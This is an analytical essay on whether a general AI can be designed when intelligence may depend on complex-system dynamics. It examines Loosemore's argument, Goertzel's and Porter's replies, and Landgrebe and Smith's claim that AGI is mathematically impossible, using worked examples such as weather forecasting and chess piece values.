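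The Game of Life, though, has only one of the four features, the same number as the planets. Its rule for births and deaths is nonlinear, but a cell's next state depends only on the present step, the rules never change, and live cells are interchangeable. Life was Loosemore's standard example of complexity, so a system can be complex without most of the features. He claimed only that having all four was enough, but even this fits badly with his remark to a reader of the 2007 paper that no fixed set of features always produces complexity. The features work better as warning signs than as a test. Members of the AGI email list soon objected that existing AI programs had all four features and worked roughly as planned. Loosemore answered that he meant a full AGI left to run on its own for a lifetime.

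### A friendly argument that Loosemore rejected

In March 2008 a reader of the paper offered Loosemore a different argument for the same premise. A planning program has to search a great many plans, and it can save much time only by ruling out some that might have been good. If anyone could predict the best plan from the basic rules, nobody would need the program. The reader connected this with computational irreducibility, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's term for a process whose outcome people can find only by running it step by step. On this view intelligence involves complexity because it has to solve problems that have no shortcuts. The reader also accepted part of Loosemore's conclusion. Good approximations seldom follow from the definition of a problem, so the builders of an AGI, who would need approximations everywhere, might have to find them by experiment.

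Loosemore declined the offer because he did not believe that hard planning problems make intelligence complex. He also saw that if he defended the idea, critics could easily dismiss his problem as pessimism about the rate of progress, since planning programs keep getting better.

Loosemore was right to refuse, because the reader had replaced system complexity with computational complexity. The builders of a slow planner know what it should compute, but Loosemore was worried about builders who do not know what is missing from their design. They would see only that it did well on small tasks and never got much further. He said the problem would not come "right through the front door" as a separate fault they could assign their best people to.

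### The concept-builder example

Later in 2008 Loosemore gave the AGI list a made-up example of how this could happen. He imagined that evolution, while improving simple nervous systems, hit on what he called concept-builder units. He described their activity as "organized mayhem". The units are permanently at war with one another and put much of their energy into the fight. Most are asleep at any given moment. Some produce new units, and now and then one becomes obsessed with what a small cluster of others is doing.

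Someone who looked inside such a mind would see something much tidier. Loosemore thought people can do this to a limited extent by introspection. The units would seem to stand for concepts, such as a chair, being upside-down, or desperation. When a new unit appeared, two existing concepts would seem to have combined to form a third. Because so much made sense, the observer would naturally take the fighting for noise and waste left over from evolution.

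An engineer might then build a cleaned-up version where every unit has a precise meaning and new units form by a precise rule. In Loosemore's story this version fails, because the original worked only through the balance among its competing units. He compared this balance to that of an ecology, where species keep each other in check without cooperating. Removing some of the mechanisms that maintained the balance would make the system's intelligence "drop like a stone".

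Loosemore did not expect intelligence to emerge suddenly out of complete randomness, and he thought that a mind might be 99% understandable. The last 1% would be some mechanism with no apparent purpose. He described it elsewhere as a few parameters that have no meaning at the level of thoughts and concepts but act as a kind of glue. As a hypothetical example, each unit could count how many of its rivals had recently become inactive, and compete harder when the count was odd. Nobody who set out to design reasoning would include such a rule, but the mind would need it if it happened to keep the competition from dying out or getting out of control.

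Loosemore gave two reasons why building the 99% and then looking for the rest would fail. The first is that the missing mechanism's intended effect has no relationship to what the mechanism looks like. Knowing that the system should form better abstract concepts, for example, doesn't help the builder work out that a unit should count its sleeping rivals. The builder can only try every possible mechanism in turn. The second reason is that there may be no addition that would give the cleaned-up version the performance of the original.

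The catalogue is as impractical as Loosemore said if the search is blind. Suppose specifying the missing mechanism takes 100 bits. There are then 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, and a machine that tested a billion a second would need 40 trillion years to get through them all. Loosemore guessed that even a billionth of evolution's effort would take forever, and a billionth of 40 trillion years is still 40,000 years. A real test would also take far longer than a billionth of a second, because the builder would have to let each candidate mind develop before measuring its intelligence.

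But evolution kept changes that helped a little and built on them, which works only if some partial versions of a mechanism are better than none. So if evolution found the odd 1%, there was once a path to it that a search could follow. Loosemore's example is still possible if the odd mechanism came early and the rest of the mind evolved around it. A builder who starts with the tidy parts would then miss that path from the start, which would also explain why the tidy version may be a dead end. This account is coherent, but it is more specific than "no relationship at all", and the example gives no reason to think it happened.

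Loosemore's own account of complex systems contains another difficulty. In 2005 he wrote that the same patterns of global behaviour recur in systems with enormously different local rules. If intelligence is like those patterns, a builder has many ways to produce it and doesn't need the particular odd mechanism that evolution used. In 2008 he suggested that the only systems in the universe able to match a human mind might be ones with a small share of this oddity. Both claims could be true if many kinds of oddity would work equally well, but then finding a suitable mechanism would take less time than if only one would work.

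### Three options for a builder

Loosemore thought that anyone who wants to build an AGI has three options, and he judged each on the assumption that minds are like the concept-builder system.

Loosemore said it would never work for a builder to make a tidy, rationalised design and hope that it needed nothing else. He thought many AI researchers were doing this, and that they reacted to the complex systems problem with fury instead of argument. He called Yudkowsky the perfect example of that reaction.

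The builder can make a tidy design and then search for whatever odd mechanisms it lacks. Loosemore attributed this approach to Goertzel and other researchers he called more enlightened. Loosemore conceded that it could conceivably work, but the builder would have to go through the catalogue of possible mechanisms.

The builder can instead copy the human cognitive system as closely as possible, since evolution has already found mechanisms that work. Loosemore favoured this option and expected that it could work if the copy was close enough that adjusting its parameters would close the remaining gap.

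Nobody knows how closely a design must match the human mind to work. One member of the list doubted that getting close would be enough, since a monkey's brain is already close to a human one. He also believed that there are other workable designs that evolution on Earth never reached. Another problem is deciding what to copy. By Loosemore's own account, the mechanisms that hold the mind together have no meaning at the level of concepts, so a copy based on introspection would reproduce the tidy 99% and leave out the rest. A neuron-by-neuron copy of the brain would presumably include everything, but Loosemore had in mind cognitive modelling, which is a different project. His option therefore requires the odd mechanisms to show up in psychological data, for example as patterns of error or delay that no tidy model predicts.

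### A risk that nobody can measure

Loosemore presented this as an argument about risk. He asked how likely it was that intelligent systems are complex, and how bad it would be to ignore that complexity if it was real. He did not claim that either the complexity or the damage was certain. He had already written in a postscript that his worry might prove wrong, which would be "extraordinarily interesting". By 2008 he had concluded that the risk was so high that people should assume the worst. He also held that nobody could ever work out exactly how large the risk was, so builders would have to choose without knowing it and would gain nothing by waiting.

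Whether to assume the worst depends as much on how well the alternative would work as on how likely minds are to be complex. Suppose that a tidy design has no chance of success if minds are complex and a 50% chance if they are not, while a close copy of human cognition has a 10% chance either way. The tidy design is then the better choice until the probability that minds are complex goes above 80%. If the copy has a 40% chance, that threshold falls to 20%. These figures are invented, and nobody had real ones in 2008. If nobody can measure the risk, the sensible policy is for some teams to pursue each option. Loosemore's complaint that almost nobody was working on his option is therefore more convincing than his advice that everyone should assume the worst.

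### Whether anyone could find out

In what he called the "final kick" of his argument, Loosemore thought that if he was right and people ignored him, they would never see clear evidence of their mistake. Researchers would start new approaches and abandon them when progress stalled, make small advances in separate areas but fail to combine them, and blame every difficulty on not having done enough work yet. He said that the previous fifty years of AI looked exactly like this.

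If Loosemore's argument is right, we should expect to lack evidence for it, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. The history he appealed to is weak support, because we would expect almost the same history if AI was simply very hard and computers were far too slow. If decades of disappointment were certain on Loosemore's view and 80% likely on the rival one, seeing them should raise the odds in his favour by a factor of only 1.25. Someone who began by giving his view one chance in five would end up at a little under one in four.

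People can still assess the argument, because Loosemore's prediction covers only those who follow the usual method, fail, and look at nothing except their own failures. If a team deduced every mechanism of a design in advance, built it, and got a machine that could learn and reason as broadly as a person, the complex systems problem would be false, or at least no obstacle. Loosemore had asked for much the same evidence in 2005, when he challenged the Bayesians to show him a working system that contained no code liable to make it complex.

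He did make the test harder to apply by saying that builders of narrow AI programs had been "mollycoddling" them by keeping them in limited surroundings, running them for short periods and supplying the meanings of their symbols. On this view, a program that breaks down without such protection supports his claim, but one that works as planned doesn't count against it, because its makers may have protected it from complexity. Excluding these successes is reasonable in itself, since his claim was always about full AGI. But he never said how large or independent a system had to be before its success would count. The only threshold he clearly accepted was human-level performance, so he could exclude any success short of that.

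The separate steps of the argument are easier to test than the whole. Researchers can measure how often people manage to derive the overall behaviour of small systems from their known rules. They can check whether the learning mechanisms in an AGI design are as tangled as Loosemore said. If anyone ever builds a machine that thinks reasonably well, they can also remove the parts that seem to make no sense and measure how far its abilities fall. The concept-builder story implies a definite result for that experiment. Nobody could run it in 2008 because no suitable machine existed, so on this point Loosemore was describing his own time when he said that people would have to choose blind.

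Loosemore was less willing to be tested in his exchange with Yudkowsky, who asked for one good predictive equation about minds from the science of complex systems. He replied that his argument was "at the paradigm level" and did not depend on any specific equation or system. This is fair, because someone can have good reasons to think no formula exists without having one to offer. But his case then depends on evidence about complex systems that he had not presented.

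### Theoretical psychology

In the 2007 paper, Loosemore also proposed a way to reach AGI, which he called theoretical psychology. Researchers would stop trying to prove in advance that a mechanism leads to intelligent behaviour. They would build many systems from mechanisms that might plausibly underlie human thought, then experiment systematically to find out how changes in the mechanisms alter the performance of the whole system. A team that might have spent ten years on one carefully justified design would instead build and test many rough ones. Loosemore claimed that the few earlier attempts at something similar had quickly produced impressive results.

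*The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto* gives the proposal more structure and addresses it to psychologists. In it, Loosemore argued that the human mind is almost certainly a partial complex system. Psychologists usually study one ability at a time, such as reading words or recognising faces, and look for the model that best fits the data on that ability. Loosemore held that models chosen this way can never converge on a single theory of the mind.

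Suppose that the best model of reading fits 95% of its data and assumes that concepts are permanent units, while the best model of face recognition fits 94% and assumes that concepts are temporary patterns. The two models cannot both describe the same mind. Another model of reading uses temporary patterns, but specialists on reading have dropped it because it fits only 90% of the data. Anyone who wanted a unified theory would have needed to keep it.

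Loosemore's solution was for researchers to write "generators" instead of single models. Each generator would produce a large set of models as its parameters varied. One parameter might control how strongly units suppress competing units, and another how long a unit lasts. A framework, or rough first version of a theory of the whole mind, would organise the generators. The researchers would then use constraint relaxation to look for a combination of models that fit together. In this method, each element places constraints on its neighbours, none of them absolute, and the elements adjust step by step until the whole settles into a state that satisfies most of the constraints fairly well. In the invented case, the second-best model of reading would be chosen because it fits with the model of faces.

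Nobody could do this by hand, and the *Manifesto* concludes that the method needs a new class of software tools. Loosemore had been making that point for years, warning in 2005 that attempts to build an AGI without serious thought about tools were likely to "end in tears".

The *Manifesto* describes a generalised form of connectionism, the study of networks of simple units that pass activity to one another. It cites a model of letter perception that the psychologists James McClelland and David Rumelhart published in 1981. Their network has units for the strokes of letters, for whole letters and for words. Consistent units activate each other and inconsistent units suppress each other until the network settles on an interpretation. People recognise a letter more easily in a word than on its own, and the model reproduces this because the word's unit sends activity back to the units for its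 letters. People also do better with letters in a made-up but pronounceable string such as "mave", which has no unit of its own. The model reproduces this too, because "mave" slightly activates the units for similar words, such as "have" and "gave", which together support the letters they share with it.

This is the sort of work Loosemore wanted more of, and it shows how a few local rules can produce behaviour that none of them specifies. But it fits his thesis poorly, because McClelland and Rumelhart knew the findings they wanted to explain, built a network to produce them, and could afterwards explain in a few sentences why it did. None of its mechanisms belongs to the meaningless 1%. A supporter of Loosemore could reply that the model covers one small ability, and that the difficulty arises when someone tries to combine hundreds of abilities.

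Loosemore's remedy, systematic experiment, also conflicts with his most pessimistic claim. If a mechanism's form has no relationship at all to what it does for the system, then researchers can only check designs one at a time, and testing a thousand reveals nothing about the next. Experiments are useful only if similar mechanisms tend to give similar results, so that a researcher who finds a slightly better system knows roughly where to look for a better one still. Loosemore must have believed something like this, because he expected a near-copy of human cognition to need only an adjustment of its parameters.

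The more defensible version of his view is therefore that the relationship exists but people can learn it only by experiment. This is still an objection to trying to deduce a mind from first principles. It is a much weaker objection to the option he assigned to Goertzel, because a builder who starts from a tidy design can also run experiments, keep what helps and adjust the parameters. The two would then disagree mainly about where to start and how far a builder can get from there before the odd mechanisms become necessary.

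## The view that such systems can still be engineered

By Loosemore's account, Goertzel readily accepted that an AGI would have system complexity. He still thought that people could design one, and his definition of unpredictable behaviour helps to explain why. In the SL4 debate of September 2005, he called an emergent behaviour unpredictable when people know they could in principle predict it from the parts, but doing so would be "extremely computationally difficult". Michael Wilson, who wanted firm limits on how an AGI's goals could change, quotes him in a reply, *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* (2005).

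### Unpredictability as a matter of cost

Goertzel's definition makes system complexity a case of computational complexity. A program and its input determine everything the program does, so anyone with enough computing power can find out what it will do by running a copy. On this view, a system's overall behaviour is hard to derive only because the derivation takes too many steps.

One advantage of this definition is that the computation needed for a prediction is a matter of degree, so people can ask how much is needed and whether a rough prediction would do. A behaviour that nobody could predict in 2005 might become predictable with a faster computer or a better method. The definition also avoids claiming that no derivation exists, which is very hard to establish. Loosemore came close to that claim in 2008, when he told the AGI list about a new proof that some properties of an idealised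 magnet cannot be computed from the forces between its atoms. He said he did not need so strong a result, since he claimed only that emergent properties could be "practically impossible to work with".

But the definition doesn't mention order. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but working it out takes more computation than anyone can carry out, so the answer would count as unpredictable and emergent. Loosemore would have called it only a hard calculation. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested a definition that doesn't depend on the amount of computation, in which emergence means getting complex and interesting function by combining simple mechanisms in simple ways. The five-cell glider in the Game of Life fits this definition well, although its path is easy to predict. Goertzel defined only the unpredictable kind of emergence, so there could also be a predictable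 kind that an engineer could use.

A more serious omission in Goertzel's definition is the difficulty of finding the parts, which a designer has to do. The definition measures how much computation it takes to predict the behaviour of the whole from parts already known. Suppose a design involves 20 yes-or-no choices, and predicting what any one version will do takes a one-day test run. If each choice helps or harms regardless of the others, the builder can find the best version in 21 runs, one for a starting version and one for each change to it. If the effect of every choice depends on all the others, the builder may have to test all 1,048,576 versions, which would take one machine about 2,900 years. Predicting the behaviour of a single version takes a day in either case. Anyone who thinks that people can engineer a complex AGI is assuming that real designs are much closer to needing 21 runs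 than a million.

Goertzel also thought that programs could show emergence with or without randomness, though he allowed that intelligence with limited resources might need stochastic algorithms, which make some choices at random. Wilson agreed, but thought emergence and randomness tended to go together in practice. Goertzel was right in principle, since the Game of Life shows emergence and contains no randomness. So a builder can't eliminate system complexity just by removing randomness from a program.

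### Novamente and OpenCog

Goertzel had argued before the SL4 debate that people could understand complex systems well enough to use them. In *Faces of Psychological Complexity*, he argued that the mind was not too complex for the existing tools of complex systems science. He based this partly on the observation that neural networks, cellular automata and other models show strikingly similar emergent behaviour, so the choice of model matters less than one might expect. Loosemore had noticed the same similarity but used it to argue that AGI designers should expect trouble.

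One pattern Goertzel had in mind is the attractor, a characteristic behaviour that a system settles into from many starting points. In the logistic map with r at 2.9, for example, runs that start at 0.2 and 0.7 both settle at about 0.655. Someone who only wants to know where the system ends up can ignore the path it takes. Goertzel hoped that psychologists would find general laws of mind, which would let designers predict how whole classes of intelligent systems behave. He also hoped that a unified theory would separate the structures every intelligence needs from the makeshift ones that evolution happened to use.

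If such laws exist, a designer could aim at a type of behaviour without following every interaction that produces it. Goertzel admitted that nobody could tell whether psychology has laws as deep as those of physics. One line of algebra gives the logistic map's resting value, 1 − 1/r, but nobody had a comparable result for a mind, so he was proposing a research programme that builders could not yet use as a method.

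Goertzel's own designs took a more practical approach. *The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001) describes how his company spent 1997 to 2000 turning an incomplete mathematical design for a general AI into detailed software plans and a large amount of code. In a message from the same spring, *How to help create a singularity* (2001), he argued that logic-based and self-organising AI each had strengths, and that the key was to work out how they fit together. He later thought it had been a mistake to build so much into Webmind explicitly. For its successor, Novamente, he wanted the simplest design from which all the varied phenomena of mind could emerge.

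Novamente's designers planned to choose its low-level parts with particular emergent results in mind, which Goertzel (2007) considered one of the things that made the system unusual. He said he had spent a lot of time working out in theory how a self and reflective awareness could arise from its learning and knowledge representation. He expected a self to emerge when many pattern-recognising agents worked together, provided they were designed to cooperate and some of them looked for patterns in the whole group. In Loosemore's concept-builder example, by contrast, the units are always in conflict. Goertzel also wanted the programmers to set the goals. He thought human goal systems were fairly unpredictable but Novamente's was better defined, and suggested that the first version could be a kind of oracle.

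These are sensible ways to limit what self-organisation can do, but a well-defined goal does not determine how a system that rewrites much of itself will pursue it. Ed Porter, a member of the AGI list who defended Novamente and its open-source relative OpenCog, acknowledged that self-organisation would help to control the system as well as represent knowledge, and that this would probably make the system harder to manage. He was still writing about what Novamente would do if someone built it, so in 2008 neither he nor Goertzel could point to a finished system in which these limits had worked.

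Goertzel replied to Loosemore on the AGI list that he and his colleagues were trying to engineer systems, not to understand a natural one. Loosemore had said that his argument was ultimately about building systems too. But Goertzel had a point, because a biologist has to study whatever parts evolution produced, while an engineer can choose parts that are easier to control. Another member of the list compared the problem to electronics. When someone with much theory and little practice designs a complicated circuit, small deviations in the components and outside disturbances can stop it working until the designer brings them under control. He thought other circuits probably work because of a messy interaction that somebody discovered by accident. He said that builders of an AGI might have to rely on such discoveries, but that they can narrow down the trial and error because they have accumulated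 knowledge and tools that evolution lacked.

### Porter's counterexamples

Porter made the most direct attempt to refute Loosemore with examples. On 23 April 2008 Loosemore told the AGI list about his blog posts describing his four features (memory, development, identity and nonlinearity). Porter replied that evening that he was sure many AI systems had all four and worked much as their designers intended, "with a little experimentation thrown in", but admitted he could not think of one offhand.

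The next day Porter offered some candidates and asked the list for evidence either way. The candidates included Soar and LIDA, two general architectures for learning and problem-solving, and Joscha Bach's MicroPsi. He went through the features in most detail for a language program that another member, Stephen Reed, was writing. The program had memory because it recorded new words and phrases, development because it got better at parsing sentences as it read, and nonlinearity because it presumably used thresholds and yes-or-no decisions. Porter guessed that it also had identity, by treating individual words within a class differently, and asked Reed to correct him. He later reported that several people had sent him examples of systems that had the four features and had generally worked as designed for years.

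Loosemore had already replied on the first evening that he had never said narrow AI, meaning programs for limited tasks, could not work, as Porter implied. He claimed that nobody could extend such programs into an AGI, because the effects of complexity would dominate once a system with the four features was "on its own for a lifetime".

Porter called this a new limitation, and it was absent from Loosemore's 2008 blog posts. The posts set no minimum for a system's size or range of tasks, so one well-understood program with all four features would refute the claim Loosemore made in them. But the limitation was already part of his argument in 2005, when he wrote that designers could not be sure of the global result until they built a complete version that "grows up whilst interacting with a real environment". His wording in 2008 was careless, but he did not invent the condition to escape Porter's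 examples.

The two also disagreed about whether the examples were narrow. Porter argued that Soar and LIDA each applied one learning architecture to many kinds of problem and could therefore count as AGIs. *Contemporary Approaches to Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2008) also listed both among projects aimed at AGI rather than narrow AI. But neither system had achieved human-level abilities or run unaided for anything like a lifetime, so they were fair counterexamples to the blog post but not to the claim Loosemore meant to defend.

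Porter's best example was Google's computing infrastructure, which he called the Googleplex. It stored enormous amounts of information, adapted its indexes automatically and distinguished individual users when it placed advertisements. Much of its decision-making was nonlinear, for example in how it handled the forms of words. It had run for about a decade, on arguably more information than many AGIs would meet in a lifetime, and had remained remarkably stable. Porter called it a type of intelligence, though not an AGI. (Goertzel had given a talk at the company, and *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, a post from 2007, gives reasons to doubt that it was building one in secret.)

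The example shows that a system can be large, run for a long time and have all four features without becoming unmanageable. But Loosemore meant the features to describe how a system's components interact, and the ones Porter listed come from different parts of a very large system. Google's original method for ranking web pages illustrates the difference. A page's rank depends on which particular pages link to it, and their ranks depend on others in turn, so the pages have identity and are thoroughly interdependent. But the formula is linear, so engineers had avoided one of the four features in that part of the system, and mathematicians can prove that repeating the calculation leads to the same ranks from any starting values. Google's staff could also watch for trouble and undo a bad change.

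Engineers would consider this ordinary good practice, though Loosemore would call it mollycoddling, and the makers of an AGI have no obvious reason to give it up. They could keep the most interdependent parts linear, or limit how fast those parts adapt, and continue to supervise the system. Wilson, who disliked relying on emergence, also thought that a system could be complex in some respects and not in others, and that plenty of existing technology already was. The Google example gives no evidence about whether an AGI could learn broadly enough under such restrictions.

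Porter then asked at what point design was supposed to fail, since Loosemore had not said how large a system must be or how much of each feature it must have. Porter concluded that the claim rested on a hunch. He was right that a warning without a threshold gives a builder little help, because the builder cannot use it to tell a safe extension of a working program from one that will fail. Loosemore could have proposed a test, such as enlarging a program step by step and recording how far its behaviour departs from its designers' predictions.

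Still, Porter had no estimate of his own. He called his view that the four features do not prevent design a "strong hunch", and he agreed that very large self-modifying systems might be hard to control. Apart from hardware and software tools, he had for years thought that the one big problem in building human-level AI was "getting it all to work together well automatically", which is close to what worried Loosemore. Porter was more optimistic partly because the human brain keeps its own self-organisation under reasonable control, by mechanisms that he thought scientists understood quite well. Loosemore had never denied that such control is possible, which is all the brain proves. He doubted that anyone could deduce the mechanisms responsible, and the brain does not settle that doubt because evolution did not deduce them.

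### Finding approximations by experiment

Writing on a blog in March 2008, the reader who offered Loosemore the argument about planning programs took a position between Loosemore's and that of people who wanted to derive an AGI mathematically. The blogger distinguished two ways analysis can fail. One is that some mathematical facts cannot be formally proved, as the mathematician Gregory Chaitin had shown. The other is computational irreducibility, which the blogger thought was the relevant difficulty for AI and much easier to live with, because running the system still gives the answer.

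The proposal was to use logic and mathematics to define the general problem, for example by settling which initial assumptions an ideal agent should make. These methods would also work for many narrow applications. Since a definition seldom supplies the approximations that an AGI needs, builders would find those by experiment.

Piece values in chess programs show how this can work. The rules of chess don't assign values to pieces. Players learned from experience that a queen is worth about nine pawns, and a programmer can adjust that figure by having two versions of a program play each other a few thousand times. The rules determine who wins each game, so the results show which version is better, and the programmer can make steady progress without being able to explain why nine works better than seven.

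A commenter on the blog objected that the whole argument would apply equally to ordinary software. The commenter wrote that people have known since Turing that no general method can work out what an arbitrary program will do. Programmers can sometimes prove a subroutine correct, but not a whole system, and they write useful software anyway. The commenter thought AI programs should be no different. The blogger replied that computer scientists prove things about algorithms every day. The blogger thought the real contrast was between proving in advance how large an algorithm's errors can be and how fast it converges, and measuring these with test data. Both agreed that any software in real use has been tested extensively.

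The commenter was too pessimistic about proof, since a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof of a small but complete operating-system kernel in 2009. But the main point holds. People can understand the program they are writing even though no method works for every program, just as a problem that is hard in the worst case isn't hard in every case. Programmers choose structures they can reason about, and they find many of the remaining faults by testing.

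Loosemore replied to the blogger that this discussion had drifted from his claim, which rested on observation of other complex systems, not on mathematical incomputability. Ordinary software is a poor guide to the odd mechanisms that worried him. A programmer who writes a sorting routine knows what it is for and can tell when it fails, but nobody would think of writing one of those mechanisms, so no amount of testing would show that it was missing.

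Loosemore also thought that an early design decision could confine builders to a range of designs that never reach human-level intelligence. They could still learn from experiments which of two versions was better, and could keep improving their system for years without leaving that range. This limits the blogger's proposal, because tuning the value a chess program gives to a queen will not enable it to hold a conversation. But it is an argument for testing a wider variety of designs, as Loosemore recommended, and not against starting from an exact definition of the problem, since builders need a common standard to compare very different designs.

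## The view that a complex mind cannot be built in software

Loosemore, Goertzel and the blogger who favoured experiment disagreed about how to find a design for an AGI, but all three thought there was one to find. Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, think there is none. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue in these steps:

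1. An AGI needs intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. AGI is therefore impossible.

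In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody will ever build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), or even a machine with the general intelligence of a crow. They call something technically impossible if present technology can't do it, physically impossible if it would break a law of physics, and mathematically impossible if a precisely stated problem has no solution for reasons within mathematics. One of their examples of the third kind is the halting problem. When they call AGI impossible, they mainly mean that it is mathematically impossible.

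The model in step 3 can be approximate. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024) quotes the book's definition, which counts a model as adequate if engineers can use it to build something that meets a given set of requirements. An approximate model qualifies if its errors don't stop the result from meeting those requirements.

### Logic systems and complex systems

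Replying to their critics in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis*, Landgrebe and Smith (2024) listed seven properties of complex systems. Simon explains them roughly as follows:

- Evolutionary character: parts come and go, and the kinds of parts and interactions can change.
- Element-dependent interactions: different kinds of parts play different roles, as proteins do in a cell, and a part can change its role.
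- Force overlay: the basic physical forces, such as gravity and electromagnetism, act together.
- Non-ergodicity: averages over the states a system could be in do not predict the path it takes.
- Drivenness: energy from outside keeps the system from settling into equilibrium.
- Context-dependence: the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps changing.
- Chaos: small differences at the start can grow into large ones.

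Any one of these makes a system complex, and in their view human intelligence has all seven. A system with none of them is a "logic system", which people can predict using logic and known mathematics. Their example is a nuclear reactor, which is a logic system until it gets out of control and becomes complex. Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, counts the Chernobyl power station as non-complex in its regular state, until the power surge of 26 April 1986 made it complex. He also counts phones, cars and the solar system as non-complex, and organisms, families, the New York Stock Exchange and the Earth's climate as complex.

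These examples suggest that the boundary is less firm than the argument requires. The book treats turbulence as a complex phenomenon, and a reactor's cooling water is turbulent even in normal operation. Engineers can still predict what they need to know about the water, which is how much heat it carries away, just as they can for the burning gas in a car engine. Three or more bodies moving under gravity can be chaotic, yet Landgrebe and Smith say people can approximate the solar system well as a logic system. So whether a system's complexity matters depends partly on what someone needs to know about it. Predicting a brain impulse by impulse may be hopeless, but some things it does, such as adding two numbers, are easy to reproduce.

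### Further than Loosemore

Loosemore thought that software could be complex. His standard example of a complex system, the Game of Life, runs on any computer. He doubted only that anyone could deduce which software would be intelligent, so he did not rule out finding it by experiment or by closely copying human cognition. Landgrebe and Smith hold that every program is a logic system. When Simon raised the Game of Life as a counterexample, they replied that a program's output can resemble that of a complex system without the program being complex. On this view, copying human cognition in software and letting programs evolve must also fail.

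Landgrebe and Smith think more computing power would not help, because no formula exists that models a mind. They don't expect quantum computers to help either. The obstacle is different for AIXI, which is a formula that no machine could run.

Simon objects that they confuse a program with the thing it represents. A program that calculates the tides is not a sea, but it can still model one. Their reply about resemblance is correct but limited. A program that models a brain does not become a brain, but by their own definition, an AGI can also be a machine that copes with the problems in human environments about as well as people do. A program whose behaviour resembled human behaviour closely enough, over a wide enough range of problems, would meet that definition whether or not it was complex.

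### Practical and logical impossibility

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, thinks the word "cannot" in step 4 is unjustified. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) distinguishes the claim that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems from the claim that no method could exist. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but give evidence only for the first. They have no proof like the one for the halting problem, which shows that a procedure for solving it would lead to a contradiction. Instead, they go through the known types of model, find each one inadequate, and add that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought the necessary advance would never come. Rapaport points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus, which people later developed.

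Landgrebe and Smith answered that mathematics can capture only regularities, and that this limit comes from the "almost certainly biological" foundations of our mathematical skills. In saying so, they conceded much of Rapaport's point. They had said in the book that a mathematical impossibility holds because of mathematics, not because of any shortcoming in human brains. A biological limit would be a good reason to expect people to struggle to model a mind, but it would not show that no model exists, or that people could not find a working program without understanding it.

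Rapaport's other objection is that an AGI doesn't need a perfect model. He uses "simulation" for producing the same results as a person by any means, and "emulation" for also going through the same steps. A pocket calculator simulates someone doing long division but does not emulate them, because it works in binary and by a different procedure. Rapaport thinks simulation is enough. Human abilities vary, so a machine only needs to fall somewhere within the human range, and a self-driving car only needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

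Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had never required perfection. That is fair, because their definition of an adequate model allows approximation, and Rapaport sometimes reads "adequate" as "perfect". But they then claimed that nobody has any idea how to produce the emulation "at any level of exactness", even for a parrot solving an unfamiliar problem while foraging.

They also need step 2, the claim that emulation is the only way. They accept that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, plays better than people, and its makers had no working model of a Go player's brain. They deny that it is intelligent, because it can't solve new kinds of problems. So both sides agree that a machine can match a human ability without copying the brain. They disagree about whether machines could match nearly all human abilities this way, and a proof that nobody can model the brain would not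 settle that.

### Coping with a complex world

A machine might also fail because of the world around it. People cope with complex systems such as markets, the weather and one another. If nobody can model these systems, perhaps people do not cope by computing. Some philosophers think minds work by dynamical coupling, in which two things continuously affect each other. They often cite the governor on a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, spinning weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine, although no part of the governor calculates anything.

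Simon reconstructs an argument of this kind from Landgrebe and Smith's work and finds two meanings of "cope" in it. People don't cope if that means doing as well as someone who had adequate models of all these systems. Nobody knows, for example, whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now. People do cope in the sense of muddling through with rules of thumb, such as packing both an umbrella and suntan lotion, but a computer can follow rules of thumb too. Simon adds that the governor is predictable engineering, so it is a logic system by Landgrebe and Smith's own standard.

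Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument was flawed but said that it was not theirs. They hold that people can apply their intelligence to any subject, and that computers can never have a will or this kind of universal intelligence. They say, for example, that no machine will look after young children in a playground or answer a heckler with a witty riposte. These tasks may be hard for machines, but it is difficult to see how the theory of complex systems rules them out, since people do both without a mathematical model of children or crowds.

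### Weather forecasting as a test

Weather has most of the properties on the list, and Smith (2023), in *ChatGPT*, gives the Earth's weather system as an example of a complex system. Weather is therefore a good test of whether an inexact model of such a system must be useless. The book, as quoted by Rapaport, claims that even an approximation is "predestined to fail" because its results will deviate exponentially from reality.

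Suppose, for illustration, that a weather forecast starts with a temperature error of half a degree, and that the error doubles every two days. The forecast is wrong by 1 degree after two days, by 4 degrees after six and by 16 after ten, when it is worthless. Halving the initial error makes the forecast useful for only two more days. Exponential deviation therefore limits how far ahead a forecast is useful, but tomorrow's forecast is still reliable.

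(Rapaport took the passage to mean that complete models of complex systems belong to NP, a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be very hard to find. This mixes up the two kinds of complexity. The passage is about errors that grow over time, while NP concerns computing time. The logistic map is chaotic, yet each step takes only a subtraction and two multiplications.)

Smith also argues that records of a complex system's past can't represent its future behaviour, so nobody can make a statistical AI model of it. Weather is a counterexample to this claim too. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast, a neural network trained on about four decades of past weather, beat the leading conventional forecast on most measures up to ten days ahead. Physics contributed to this success, because scientists had used a conventional weather model to fill gaps in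 the records. In a footnote, Smith narrows his claim to predictions good enough for engineering a system that simulates the behaviour, but GraphCast simulates the weather for a few days at a time.

A machine that acts in the world can often manage with short forecasts. A driver keeps checking the road instead of predicting the whole journey in advance, so her errors have little time to grow. Weather forecasters similarly restart their models from new measurements several times a day.

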